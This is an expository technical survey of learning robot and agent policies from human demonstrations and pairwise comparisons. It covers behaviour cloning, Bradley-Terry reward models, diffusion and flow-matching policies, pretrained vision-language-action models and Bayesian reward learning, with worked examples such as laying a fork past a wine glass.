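# Learning robot and agent policies from human demonstrations and pairwise preferences

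## What demonstrations and comparisons each tell a learner

A policy is the rule by which a robot or software agent chooses its actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network that takes in the machine's observations and outputs its next action. People can teach a policy by performing the task themselves while a computer records them, or by watching two of the machine's own attempts and picking the better one. Much work in robot learning uses both methods because they provide different information and fail in different ways.

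A robot arm setting a table receives an observation ten times a second, made up of the images from its cameras and the angles of its joints. It responds to each observation with an action, a small set of numbers that set where the joints and the gripper go next. Laying one fork might take thirty seconds, and the full sequence of 300 observations and 300 actions is called a trajectory. A clip is a piece of a trajectory a second or two long. A demonstration is the trajectory recorded when a person lays the fork by steering the arm by remote control. If the arm instead makes two attempts on its own and a person, called an annotator, picks the better one, that choice is a comparison.

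### Copying the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning is the simplest use of demonstrations. It treats them as an ordinary supervised-learning problem, like labelling photographs: the observation is the input, the person's action is the correct label, and training adjusts the policy $\pi$ until it gives the demonstrated actions high probability. With $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, a common version solves

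$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\;-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t^i\mid o_t^i)$$

where $o_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the observation and the action at step $t$ of demonstration $i$. Nothing in the sum requires running the robot. Sometimes that is enough. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a quadrotor that learned to fly down a forest trail from images taken by cameras on a hiker, with the hiker's walking directions as the labels.

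Training only on recorded demonstrations is convenient, but it also limits the policy to observations that arose while a person was in control. If the arm closes its gripper a centimetre off, the fork may tilt to an angle at which no demonstrator ever held it. The policy's next action is then close to a guess, and a bad guess takes the arm further from anything in the data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also uses the example of a misaligned grasp, and concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy runs.

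The classic bound on the damage appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the clone picks a wrong action in a state the demonstrator would visit, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

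where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy. One factor of $T$ counts the steps at which a first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps of trouble that can follow it. For the fork, take $T=300$ and a mistake once in a thousand steps. If the arm recovered from each mistake at once, it would spend 0.3 steps in error per attempt on average. If the first mistake threw it off for the rest of the attempt, the average would be about 41. Ross and colleagues note that the quadratic growth is real for some problems, and their remedy, DAgger, asks the expert for the right action in the states that the learned policy itself visits.

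The bound does not settle how often cloning performs this badly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reanalysed cloning with the logarithmic loss given above. They found that the shortfall in performance grows only linearly with the length of the task when the expert is deterministic, the network can represent the expert's policy, and the network uses the same parameters at every step. If the total reward also has a fixed range, the shortfall does not grow with the length of the task. Their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with these results.

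In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reach a more pessimistic result for continuous actions, such as those of robot arms. The milder guarantees require a clone that reproduces the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is realistic with a finite set of actions but not with real-valued joint positions. The paper constructs control systems in which disturbances die out without intervention and the expert is smooth and deterministic. It proves that any smooth, deterministic clone can still make errors that become exponentially larger than its errors on the demonstrations as the task gets longer. This happens because the demonstrations fit two possible systems equally well, and a policy that imitates well enough to match the data destabilises one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually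 did better than every learned policy.

That is a deliberately constructed worst case, and the same paper lists ways to avoid it. A policy can output several future actions at once (an action chunk) or sample its actions from a learned distribution (a generative policy). Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the intended path also help, even for plain cloning.

*Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) compares cloned policies with an expert on a dexterous manipulation task. At normal speed, a clone trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded in 27% of attempts. With 100 demonstrations it reached 44%, and with 297 it reached 100%, matching the expert. At 1.5 times normal speed, which the demonstrations also covered, the expert completed 99 episodes and the clone 91. At 2.25 times normal speed, just outside the demonstrated range, the gap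 was 44 percentage points. More demonstrations greatly improved success at normal speed, where the test looked easiest, but a perfect score there was a poor guide to performance just outside the demonstrated range.

### Why a copy rarely beats the original

Even a clone that never drifted would be limited by the demonstrator's skill. A policy best meets the cloning objective by behaving exactly as the demonstrator did, so if the person steering the arm fumbles with the fork for four seconds, a perfect clone will too. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes the poor quality of many robot demonstrations to the difficulty of remote control, the number of joints to manage at once and the limits of human attention.

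In *π*0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) accept the ceiling as a known property of imitation and try to get past it. Their robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes, and learned from their own attempts and expert corrections as well as demonstrations. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

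Inferring the demonstrator's goal instead of copying the actions does not by itself enable a learner to outperform the demonstrator. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a learner that assumes the demonstrations are nearly optimal will treat the demonstrator's failings as part of the goal.

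In at least one exception, a model trained purely to imitate chess games sometimes played better than every player in its data (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Transcendence*). It did so when sampled at low temperature, which favours the moves the model assigns the highest probability. This plausibly works because different players blunder in different places, so the most popular move is often better than any one player's habit. Low-temperature sampling would not help much with a single operator who is slow in the same way every time.

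### Turning answers into a reward

A comparison contains no action to copy, so the learner needs some way to turn answers into a quantity it can optimise. The usual device is a reward model, a second network $\hat r$ that scores each step of behaviour. Adding up the scores over a clip gives its summed reward $R$. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons, links those sums to the annotator's choice between clips $A$ and $B$:

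$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If the two clips have summed rewards of 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the first. Equal sums give 50%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ so that these predicted probabilities agree with the recorded answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that set the pattern for most later work, minimise the cross-entropy loss

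$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(A,B,\mu)}\Big[\mu_A\log P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\log P(B\succ A)\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 for the clip the annotator chose and 0 for the other, or one half for each if the annotator calls a tie. In the example above, choosing the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss, and choosing the second adds 1.31. Training therefore changes the scores most when an answer contradicts them. Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that the annotator could not compare and allowed for a 10% chance that any answer was random.

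The formula uses only the difference $R(A)-R(B)$, so adding 5 to the score of every step leaves every prediction unchanged when the clips are of equal length. The answers therefore cannot determine the zero point of the scores. This matters if the arm can finish early, because an extra 5 points for every step spent working would reward it for taking longer.

Comparisons also determine the scale of the scores only loosely. Multiplying both sums by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the predicted probability from 73% to more than 99.99%. The scale is set, if at all, by how often annotators contradict the ranking, which measures their consistency rather than how much better one place setting is than another. If they never contradict it, the loss keeps falling as the scores grow. In practice, researchers impose a convention. Christiano and colleagues, for example, rescaled the predicted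 rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training the policy on them.

### What each kind of feedback is worth

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and less when the reward model already predicts the answer. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per question, so they could provide at most roughly 700 to 1,200 bits an hour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) put the rate at only a few hundred in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The thirty-second demonstration with the fork contains 2,400 numbers, recorded from seven joints and a gripper. Successive actions are so alike that these hold far less useful information than 2,400 independent numbers would, but the demonstration still shows the learner what to do at every step, including in situations that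 the arm would never have reached by itself.

However, demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, reports that specialising a general-purpose robot model usually takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations per task, mostly given by remote control, which few people outside a laboratory can provide. Comparing two attempts requires only the ability to judge which is better, much as a sports coach can improve an athlete whose performance the coach could never match.

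Comparisons are most clearly useful when nobody can demonstrate the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. They made the comparisons themselves, so these figures are for annotators who knew exactly what they wanted.

Comparisons also show a learner which behavior is better, which demonstrations alone do not. Brown and colleagues give the example of a reward function that is zero everywhere. Any set of demonstrations is optimal under this function because no behavior can score higher, but a single pair in which one trajectory ranks above the other rules it out. Their method learned a reward from ranked, mostly poor trajectories and trained agents that often scored more than twice as high as the best trajectory in the set. In the simulated robot tasks,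 the rankings came from the true reward rather than from people, so those results show how well the method works with accurate rankings but not how good human rankings are.

An annotator comparing clips can judge only what the policy already does. If the arm has never managed to lift a fork, every pair of clips shows two failures. The annotator can favour the one in which the gripper came closer, but can't convey that forks go on the left. A demonstration can show both how to lift the fork and where to put it.

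### The loop

Putting the two together gives a procedure that most of the methods in this field share:

1. A person demonstrates the task.
2. Behaviour cloning turns the demonstrations into a starting policy.
3. The robot runs the policy and records what happens.
4. An annotator compares pairs of clips from those recordings.
5. Training fits the reward model to all the answers so far, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) then adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
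6. The robot runs the updated policy, and the cycle returns to step 4 with fresh clips.

Ibarz and colleagues explicitly describe this order for Atari games. Some later methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but keep the other steps.

The repetition in step 6 is needed because a reward model is reliable only for the kinds of behaviour that annotators have judged, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from them. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training, using a simulated annotator, a program that answers from the game's true score. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned only the part of the goal that the early comparisons had captured. It learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the volleys went on indefinitely.

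In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli were already learning policies from comparisons between short trajectories, but they assumed a reward built on hand-coded features and simulated the human answers with their own statistical model. Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with deep networks and the simulated answers with real ones, and they started from an untrained policy rather than from demonstrations. With 700 human answers per task, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. However, each of these results comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the tasks. Atari was harder, and with 5,500 answers the agents improved on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. Language models are commonly trained first on example answers and then on people's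 comparisons between answers, and Bıyık calls learning from preferences the standard technique for aligning such models with what people want.

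## Training the first policy from demonstrations

How well behaviour cloning works depends partly on what kinds of behaviour the policy can represent. Suppose a wine glass stands between the arm and the fork's place, and half the demonstrators carried the fork past the left of the glass and half past the right. Let -1 stand for going left, +1 for going right and 0 for going straight into the glass.

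A regression policy outputs a single action, trained to minimise its average squared distance from the demonstrated actions. When half of those actions are +1 and half are −1, an output of +1 matches half of them and misses the rest by 2, so its average squared error is 2. An output of 0 misses every action by 1, so its average squared error is 1. The policy therefore learns to output 0, which no demonstrator chose, and the arm hits the glass.

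### Gaussians, mixtures and tokens

A Gaussian policy outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each observation $o$, then samples its action $a$ from the bell curve they define:

$$\log\pi(a\mid o)=-\frac{(a-\mu(o))^2}{2\sigma(o)^2}-\log\sigma(o)-\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

With $\sigma$ fixed, maximising this log-likelihood is the same as minimising squared error. If training also fits $\sigma$, the best fit to the glass data has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 38% of samples land within 0.5 of the glass, and the most likely action is still to hit it.

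A mixture policy adds several weighted bell curves together. Two curves, centred on -1 and +1, describe the glass data well. However, the designer has to choose the number of curves in advance, without knowing how many distinct ways of doing a task a few hundred demonstrations contain.

Token policies avoid that choice. They divide the range of each action into bins and give every bin a probability, much as a language model gives a probability to every possible next word. The bins around -1 and +1 get about half the probability each, and the bins around 0 get almost none. If an action consists of several numbers, the policy outputs the tokens $u_1,\dots,u_m$ one after another, each conditional on those before it:

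$$\pi(u_1,\dots,u_m\mid o)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p(u_j\mid o,u_1,\dots,u_{j-1})$$

The bins limit precision, which matters when a plug has to fit a socket.

### Action chunks

A policy that gives each side of the glass its correct probability can still hit the glass if it chooses again every tenth of a second. While the arm is far enough away for both routes to be open, each new sample is close to a coin toss, and the chance that ten fair tosses all favour the same side is 1 in 512. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed this problem on Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can go round the block on either side. BET, an earlier policy that predicts discrete clusters of actions, failed to commit to one side.

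The usual remedy is for the policy to output an action chunk, which is a sequence of actions, so that one sample determines the route for the whole sequence. Chi and colleagues' policy predicts a sequence, executes the first part, and then predicts a new one from fresh observations. Executing eight steps before replanning worked best on most of their tasks. Executing more steps made the robot slow to react, because it ignores new observations until it replans. The policy can still switch routes when it replans, so chunking makes hesitation rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

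Chunks also help with the brief pauses people often make while steering a robot by remote control. A policy that predicts one action at a time can learn from these pauses to keep a stationary arm still, which leaves the robot stuck. A chunk that extends past the end of the pause includes the movement that follows. In Chi and colleagues' real-robot experiments, two single-step methods often got stuck when the researchers left the pauses in the training data.

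Predicting many actions at once makes the output much larger. Fifty actions for an arm with seven joints and a gripper require 400 numbers. The bell curves of a mixture policy would have to cover a 400-dimensional space, and a plain token policy would have to output 400 tokens in sequence. Diffusion policies use a method from image generators, which handle far larger outputs.

### Diffusion policies

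A diffusion policy learns to remove noise from action chunks. Let $a^0$ be a chunk from a demonstration. Training picks a noise level $k$ between 1 and $K$ at random, draws Gaussian noise $\varepsilon^k$ of the size that belongs to that level, and adds it:

$$a^k=a^0+\varepsilon^k$$

At level 1 the chunk is almost intact, and at level $K$ the noise swamps it. (Implementations usually also shrink the clean chunk as the noise grows, a detail that Chi and colleagues leave out of their notation.) A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ takes in the observation, the noisy chunk and the level, and training adjusts it to predict the noise:

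$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon^k-\varepsilon_\theta(o,a^k,k)\big\|^2$$

To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise $a^K$ and applies the following update for $k=K,K-1,\dots,1$:

$$a^{k-1}=\alpha\big(a^k-\gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(o,a^k,k)+\xi\big),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Each pass subtracts part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise $\xi$ and rescales the result. The constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ follow a fixed schedule over the levels. The last pass leaves a clean chunk, which the robot starts to execute.

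The loss is still a squared error, so the network still learns an average, but only over the clean actions that could plausibly have produced the noisy one. In the glass example, suppose the noisy value is 0.3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this value is weak evidence about the side, and the average clean action is 0.29. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same value is much stronger evidence for the right side, and the average is 0.83. As the noise level falls, a sample slightly right of centre moves towards +1, and one slightly left of centre moves towards -1.

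### Flow-matching policies

Flow matching reaches the same end with simpler formulas. Let $z$ be a random noise sample and $a$ a demonstrated chunk. A straight line joins them:

$$x_t=(1-t)z+ta$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the action) within a single act of sampling, and has nothing to do with the robot's time steps. A point moving along the line has the constant velocity $a-z$, and training fits a network $v_\theta$ to that velocity:

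$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,o,t)-(a-z)\big\|^2$$

To sample, the policy draws a noise value $x_0$ and follows the learned velocities in small steps of size $\delta$, a procedure known as Euler's method:

$$x_{t+\delta}=x_t+\delta\,v_\theta(x_t,o,t)$$

One training pair from the glass data has $z=-0.2$ and $a=1$. Halfway along the line between them, the point is at $0.5\times(-0.2)+0.5\times 1=0.4$, and the target velocity is $1-(-0.2)=1.2$. But a line from a noise value of 1.8 to the action -1 also passes through 0.4 at the halfway mark, with a velocity of -2.8. A noise value of 1.8 is less likely than -0.2, so about 83% of the lines through that point end at +1 and 17% end at -1. The network learns the weighted average velocity, $0.83\times1.2+0.17\times(-2.8)\approx0.53$. If sampling uses ten steps, $\delta=0.1$, so the next step moves the point from 0.4 to about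 0.45, and four more steps take it to +1.

In this example, positive starting noise leads to +1 and negative noise leads to -1. A start at exactly 0 stays at 0 and hits the glass, which becomes useful below as a test of whether a trained policy has learned separate modes. (A mode is a cluster of likely actions, such as passing on the left.)

A smooth network also cannot separate the two sides perfectly. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy whose output changes only gradually with the noise cannot give much probability to many well-separated modes, because some noise values have to map to the space between them. For example, if the policy can stretch differences in the noise by at most a factor of ten, at least 4% of samples in a symmetric version of the glass problem land within 0.5 of the glass.

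### Where the gains came from

In 2023, Chi and colleagues tested diffusion policies on 15 tasks from four benchmarks and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over the best earlier methods. This improvement is relative, so a rise in success rate from 0.71 to 0.94 counts as 32%. On the easiest tasks, such as lifting a cube, a mixture policy already succeeded 100% of the time. The clearest result came from a harder version of Push-T on a real robot. After 136 demonstrations, the diffusion policy succeeded in 95% of attempts and the best mixture policy in 20%. The best version of IBC, which searches for the action that a learned function scores best, never succeeded.

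*Diffusion Policy* attributes much of the improvement to the ability to represent several modes, but its results suggest that something else mattered too. On Tool-Hang, a simulated precision task, a diffusion policy built on a transformer reached 100% success when given the exact positions of the objects. One built on a convolutional network reached 50%, below the mixture policy's 67%. With camera images as input, the convolutional version reached 95% and the transformer 76%.

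In late 2025, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, controlled for the network. They took the architectures that researchers had developed for diffusion and flow policies, trained them by plain regression, and compared them with flow policies on 28 benchmarks. Flow won by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. On the four suites of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household-style tasks, the scores were close:

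| Method | Object | Goal | Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (squared error) | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 78.0% |
| Flow matching | 97.4% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 81.6% |
| Two-step regression | 95.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 82.2% |

They also checked directly for separate modes. In the glass example, starting from zero noise or averaging many samples produces a collision. On Push-T, their flow policy scored 0.97 with random noise, 0.97 with zero noise and 0.95 with the average of 64 samples. Results on a simulated kitchen and on Tool-Hang were similar. At a point where the T-shaped block could go round either way equally well, all the samples went to one side. Chi and colleagues had reported an even split between left and right on the same task, though with a diffusion policy.

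Pan and colleagues' explanation is that a few hundred demonstrations, scattered over a huge space of possible camera images, rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. A regression policy can then pass the glass on the left from one starting position and on the right from another, because it never has to do both from the same position. Datres and colleagues also found few genuinely conflicting actions in standard simulated benchmarks.

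Conflicting demonstrations may still explain part of flow's advantage over regression on precise tasks. On Tool-Hang, flow succeeded in 78% of attempts and regression in 58%. When Pan and colleagues replaced the human data with data from a policy that always acts the same way in the same state, flow succeeded in 72% and regression in 64%. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8 but did not close, so conflicting demonstrations cannot be its only cause.

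The two-step regression in the table isolates another strength of flow policies. Its first pass predicts the action from the observation alone, and its second pass refines that prediction. During training, the second pass receives the demonstrated action mixed with a little noise. This policy essentially matched flow without learning a distribution. Noise without the second pass did no better than ordinary regression, and the second pass without noise did worse. All these methods copied unseen demonstrations about equally accurately, so Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit to behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where the refined predictions stay closer to plausible actions.

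Most of this evidence concerns success rates on single tasks in simulation. Outside that setting, conflicts between valid actions can be common. In driving, for example, the same view of a junction allows a left or a right turn if no route is specified. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy could produce both turns but drove inconsistently through complex streets. The paper proposes adding an ordinary regression loss during training to improve what the network learns from the images, without changing the sampling.

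### Large pretrained policies and the demonstrations they need

Since 2024, much of the work on robot arms has started from vision-language-action models, large pretrained policies that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. An influential design is π0, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built from a 3-billion-parameter model of images and text. They added a smaller network of 300 million parameters that produces actions by flow matching. The policy outputs chunks of 50 actions in ten Euler steps, at up to 50 actions a second. (The π0 paper prints the target velocity as noise minus action. With its own path and sampler, that sign would carry samples away from the demonstrated actions, and the formulas above use the sign that works.)

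Black and colleagues pretrained π0 on public datasets and about 10,000 hours of their own robot data, which covered seven kinds of robot and 68 broadly defined tasks. They then fine-tuned it on cleaner data for each target task, using about 5 hours for the simplest and 100 or more for the hardest. At thirty seconds per attempt, as in laying the fork, 5 hours would be 600 demonstrations.

One argument for pretraining on varied data before training on skilled demonstrations is that skilled demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy learns little from them about how to recover from one. It can learn this from the varied data, which includes errors and corrections, and then learn to do the task fluently from the skilled demonstrations. In tests with ten trials per task, pretrained models often outperformed the same model trained from scratch, sometimes by a factor of two. The benefit was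 larger for tasks that resembled the pretraining data.

Its successor, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), was first trained to output compressed action tokens, because large models learn faster from tokens. Generating tokens one by one is too slow for real-time control, so the team then added a flow-matching network that produces a whole chunk of actions in ten steps. When it runs, the model first writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then generates the actions for it.

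The training data included about 400 hours from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage came from other sources, including other robots and the web. In mock homes, a model trained on 104 other locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Both kinds of model did much worse when trained without the data from other sources. Broad data can therefore substitute for demonstrations from the exact place where the robot will work, although most laboratories can't collect it.

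Most users start from such a model or train a small one, and collect far fewer demonstrations:

| Work | Starting point | Demonstrations per task | Success before any human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Untrained policy | 90 to 250 on real robots | 95% on real Push-T (136 demonstrations) |
| Machado and colleagues | Small, untrained flow policy | 50 | 63% over four household tasks |
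| Machado and colleagues | π0 | 50 | 72% over the same tasks |
| Tang and colleagues | π0.5 | 50 | 69% over four plug-insertion tasks |

Machado, Chapin and colleagues (2026) report the figures in the middle two rows in *Flowing With Purpose*. Each figure is based on 60 trials, so π0 succeeded only five more times than the small flow policy, despite its pretraining and about thirty times as many parameters. Their method predicts the kind of movement that should come next and starts the flow from noise suited to it, and it reached 87% with the same small network. They think the flow is hard to learn when a single cloud of noise has to spread to many separate groups of actions.

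The last row comes from *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned π0.5 to plug in connectors such as USB and Ethernet. Success rates ranged from 66% to 72% across the four tasks, with 50 trials each. A policy in this range is well suited to comparisons because it produces both successes and failures for people to judge.

### What later training needs from a policy

Success rate is only one reason to choose one form of policy over another. Learning from comparisons may also require computing the probability of a particular action chunk, drawing many samples quickly, generating varied attempts from the same starting point, or influencing the policy without retraining it.

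| Form | Likelihood of a given chunk | Network passes per sample | Several modes | Steering during sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Exact, one pass | 1 | No | Shift the mean |
| Mixture | Exact, one pass | 1 | Up to the number of components | Favour one component |
| Tokens | Exact for the token sequence, one pass | One per token | Yes | Change the token probabilities |
| Diffusion | No cheap exact value | Often about 10 | Yes, if training captures them | Push the sample at each step |
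| Flow matching | Exact only at high cost | Often about 10 | Yes, if training captures them | Push the sample at each step |

Computing the likelihood of an action chunk is the main difficulty with diffusion and flow policies. Direct preference optimization, for example, needs this likelihood because it scores a chunk by how much likelier it is under the new policy than under a reference policy. With a Gaussian policy, the network outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the likelihood follows from the Gaussian density formula. With a token policy, the likelihood is the product of the token probabilities. Sampling takes one pass per token, but a transformer can score a known sequence in a single pass.

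A diffusion policy can arrive at the same chunk by infinitely many denoising paths. Its likelihood is the total over all of them:

$$\pi(a^0\mid o)=\int p(a^K)\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_\theta(a^{k-1}\mid a^k,o)\;da^1\cdots da^K$$

This integral has no closed form, but every factor inside it is Gaussian. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) therefore scores the whole recorded path instead of the final chunk, using the product of these factors, which is exact and easy to calculate. This requires a record of the path, which exists for chunks that the policy sampled but not for a person's demonstration.

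A flow policy has only one path from each noise sample to a chunk, so an exact formula exists:

$$\log\pi(a\mid o)=\log p(z)-\int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(x_t,o,t)\,dt$$

Here $z$ is the noise that leads to $a$, found by running the flow backwards. The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v_\theta$ measures how fast neighbouring samples spread apart, which lowers the probability density. For a chunk of 400 numbers, computing the divergence exactly takes about 400 derivative calculations at each step, or 4,000 over ten steps. Random estimates take less computation but are noisy, and training on the result requires differentiating through the whole calculation.

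Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, use the flow-matching loss on an action chunk in place of its negative log-likelihood, reasoning that a policy predicts the velocities well for chunks it is likely to produce. The loss needs only a few forward passes, much less computation than the likelihood, and works for human actions as well as the policy's own. It is an approximation, so two chunks with the same loss may not be equally likely.

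Slow sampling used to be a more serious obstacle. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used a faster sampler with 10 steps, which took a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card. π0 processes the images once and reruns only the smaller action network at each step. Each sample yields a whole chunk of actions, so the robot can keep moving while the policy computes the next one.

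The main advantage of diffusion and flow policies also comes from step-by-step sampling, which lets something else push the sample while it forms. Tang and colleagues leave π0.5 unchanged and, at every step, add a term to its velocity that points towards actions a separately trained model scores as preferable. The timing of the push matters. In the glass example, noise that starts at 0.2 would normally end at +1. A constant push of -1.5 from the first step sends it to the left of the glass, at about -1.15. If the same push starts halfway through, when the sample is at 0.4, the sample stays on the right and ends at about 0.85, because by then its side is nearly settled.

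### Signs of a poor starting policy

A missing mode is the easiest fault to overlook, because a policy that always passes to the right of a glass may never fail. But an annotator who would prefer the arm to pass on the left never sees a clip of that and so cannot express the preference. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that trained diffusion policies often concentrate on a single mode for each observation, even when the demonstrator used several. Part of the reason is that these networks come close to memorising training sets of the usual size. Concentrating on one mode hurts any later procedure that samples many candidate actions and picks the best.

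Plotting several dozen chunks drawn from the same observation shows whether this has happened. Variety across whole runs is weaker evidence. Pan and colleagues ran policies 1,000 times each in a simulated kitchen where demonstrators had done the subtasks in different orders, and regression varied the order about as much as flow matching did. The regression policy has no randomness, so all of that variety came from differences between the situations it encountered. An annotator would see different orders in different runs, but two runs from an identical starting point would look the same.

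Hesitation is easier to spot on video, where the arm wavers or stops in front of the glass. On the real Push-T task, Chi and colleagues' mixture policy got stuck beside the block in 8 of 20 attempts, usually when it should have finished pushing and moved away. At the same point, IBC left the block too early in 6 of 20. The demonstrators had made small final adjustments of varying length before moving on, so the data paired similar images with both further adjustment and leaving. Pauses in the recordings made this ambiguity worse.

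When a policy fails outside the demonstrated states, it often looks competent but does the wrong thing for the situation. For example, after a missed grasp, the arm may carry on smoothly to the place setting with nothing in its gripper. On Tang and colleagues' tasks, small errors in estimating a connector's position or angle were enough to prevent insertion. Starting some test runs from slightly displaced positions exposes this weakness in a policy before annotators spend time comparing its runs. If almost every displaced run fails, a few demonstrations of recovery are likely to help more than comparisons.

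## Learning a reward from demonstrations and comparisons together

Behaviour cloning uses demonstrations only to train the policy, but they are also evidence about the reward. If a person steers the fork around the wine glass rather than over it, they probably care about the glass. A learner that doesn't use this evidence has to infer the same preference from pairwise comparisons, each of which provides at most one bit of information.

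Researchers have combined demonstrations and comparisons in two main ways. Bayesian methods start from a short list of features that might matter, such as speed and distance from the glass, and estimate how much each one matters. Neural-network methods learn the reward directly from observations. They don't need such a list, but they usually need far more data.

### Demonstrations as a prior

DemPref is a Bayesian method for robots. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced it, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, developed it further. It assumes that the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features:

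$$R(\xi)=\omega\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

The features $\Phi$ are quantities that the designer chooses in advance, such as the arm's average distance from the glass. The learner has to find only the weights $\omega$, and it keeps a probability distribution over them. A demonstration $\xi_D$ changes that distribution through the likelihood

$$P(\xi_D\mid\omega)\propto e^{\beta_D R(\xi_D)}$$

and an answer changes it through the Bradley–Terry model:

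$$P(A\succ B\mid\omega)=\frac{e^{\beta_R R(A)}}{e^{\beta_R R(A)}+e^{\beta_R R(B)}}$$

The constants $\beta_D$ and $\beta_R$ set how reliable the person is at each job. At zero, every demonstration or answer is equally likely whatever the person wants, so it carries no information. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each demonstration and each answer $q_j$:

$$P(\omega\mid\text{data})\propto P(\omega)\prod_i P(\xi_D^i\mid\omega)\prod_j P(q_j\mid\omega)$$

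Suppose there are three candidate rewards for laying the fork, all equally likely at first. The demonstrator sweeps the fork quickly past the glass. Later, the same person compares two clips and picks the slower one, in which the fork stays well clear of the glass.

| Candidate reward | Likelihood of the demonstration | Likelihood of the answer | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly speed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
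| Speed and clearance equally | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Mostly clearance | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The products add up to 0.54, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior. The demonstration still has the most influence, but the effect of the answers accumulates. If further questions produce answers with the same likelihoods, the middle candidate becomes the most probable after the second answer, and "mostly clearance" does after the fifth.

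People can demonstrate behavior that they would not want from a robot. Palan and colleagues cite research on driving in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did themselves.

DemPref's formula for demonstrations is an approximation because it omits the denominator, which changes with $\omega$. The full denominator would sum over every trajectory the robot could have made, whereas the denominator for a comparison has only two terms, one for each clip. As a result of the omission, a demonstration raises the weight of any feature with a high total, even if that total would be high in every possible trajectory. A low $\beta_D$ limits the error, and Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 in most of their experiments.

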